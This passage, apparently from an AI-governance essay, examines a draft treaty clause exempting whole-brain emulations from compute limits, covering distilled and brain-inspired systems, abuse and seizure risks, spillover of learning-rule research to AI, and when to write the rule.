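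**The distilled copy** fails paragraph 1 because its connections come from training. Partly distilled copies are harder to write a rule for. An operator short of chips might replace the cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, with a small trained network and leave the rest unchanged. The clause would disqualify that emulation, even if the emulated person noticed no difference. Drafters could allow some replacement, but then they would have to specify how much.

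Distillation also reveals a gap in how Aguirre counts compute. A model's total includes the compute used to train any larger model that supplied its data, but the count stops where "a human has provided a significant change to the input". If an emulated person counts as human, the count would stop at their writing, and the distilled model's total would leave out the compute used to run them.

**The brain-inspired system** can't qualify by its label alone, because the exemption depends on where its connections came from. A developer could try to get around this by starting from a real scan. A mouse brain has about 130 billion synapses, in the same range as the number of parameters in some large language models, so its wiring combined with an invented learning rule would be a large trainable network derived from a real brain. Paragraph 1 therefore requires a learning rule measured in the species,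 and it admits only neurons from one scan, so nobody can join a thousand mouse brains together. But neuroscientists don't yet know which plasticity rules an emulation needs. Until they do, the technical body would have few rules it could accept, and the clause might not exempt any emulation that learns.

### Would people abuse it?

The stricter the treaty, the more an exemption is worth. If nobody may train an AI above 10^24 FLOP, permission to run 50,000 chips indefinitely would be one of the most valuable permits in the world. AI companies would lobby to widen the exemption, and could benefit as computer makers did when export limits kept rising. An operator could also get the exemption honestly and later decide to train AI on the machine, or a government could seize it.

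Faking an emulation would be difficult because it would require a scan of a human brain, and making one in a decade would take about 19,000 of today's fastest microscopes. Copying an existing scan would be much easier, so regulators would have to track scans as well as chips.

Seizure of the machines is the harder problem. Switching off the chips' matrix units would give inspectors about a week to react instead of 11 hours, provided that nobody could quickly switch the units back on. That might be tolerable for two or three machines that every intelligence agency was watching, but it would not be for hundreds. The risk of seizure is therefore a strong objection to any plan for a thousand emulated researchers.

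### Would emulation research speed up AI?

An emulation project has to work out how neurons compute and how synapses change during learning. It will discover some of this long before it can copy a whole person, and AI developers could use those partial results. Scher and colleagues observe that modern AI needs far more data than a human does, and take this as a sign that much more efficient algorithms exist. The brain is the obvious place to look for them. An unfinished project might therefore give AI developers a better learning algorithm without producing an emulation.

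Gaps in the data make this worse. If modellers can't measure some part of the brain, they will be tempted to train a network to replace it. Each of these networks makes the model more capable without making it much more like a human, which was the reason for trusting it.

One reply is that copying a brain doesn't require understanding it. Tracing its wiring shows which cells connect, and a frozen emulation could run without anyone knowing how the brain learns. This argument works well for connectomics, but not for an emulation that learns, which is the kind that could do research.

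Another reply is that AI has advanced very quickly with little help from neuroscience, so a little more help would change nothing. That is reasonable today but much weaker under a treaty that has banned ordinary research on AI algorithms, because brain research might then be the fastest remaining route to better algorithms. A compute limit wouldn't contain the damage either, since a better learning algorithm is dangerous because it needs less compute.

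This objection should worry supporters of emulation more than the other two, and paragraph 5 of the sample clause is too permissive to address it. A better version would protect connectomics and frozen emulations from a ban but let governments keep discoveries about learning rules confidential. The United States did something like this with nuclear physics in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information on certain topics secret from the moment anyone produced it. Secrecy would have a serious drawback, because scientists can't check a learning rule they aren't allowed to see.

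### Is it too early to write the rule?

In the survey of neuroscientists, the median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125, so an exemption written now would govern machines that nobody can describe in detail. Compute thresholds also go out of date. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a threshold left unchanged for ten years would allow models equivalent to ones trained today with 10,000 times the threshold's compute.

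This is a reason to avoid numbers, and the sample clause has few. It depends mostly on where a model's connections came from, a test that should still make sense in fifty years. Waiting to write an exemption would also leave emulation under the existing rules, which fit it badly.

Drafters could write the part of the exemption that covers animal brains now, since people are already building models of them. For human brains, they could settle only who decides and by what vote. The voting rule matters more than the wording because, under the draft's usual procedure, either the United States or China could block a human emulation forever. Letting a licence stand unless both objected would solve that, but neither government seems likely to agree while the computer running the emulation could also train a dangerous AI overnight.
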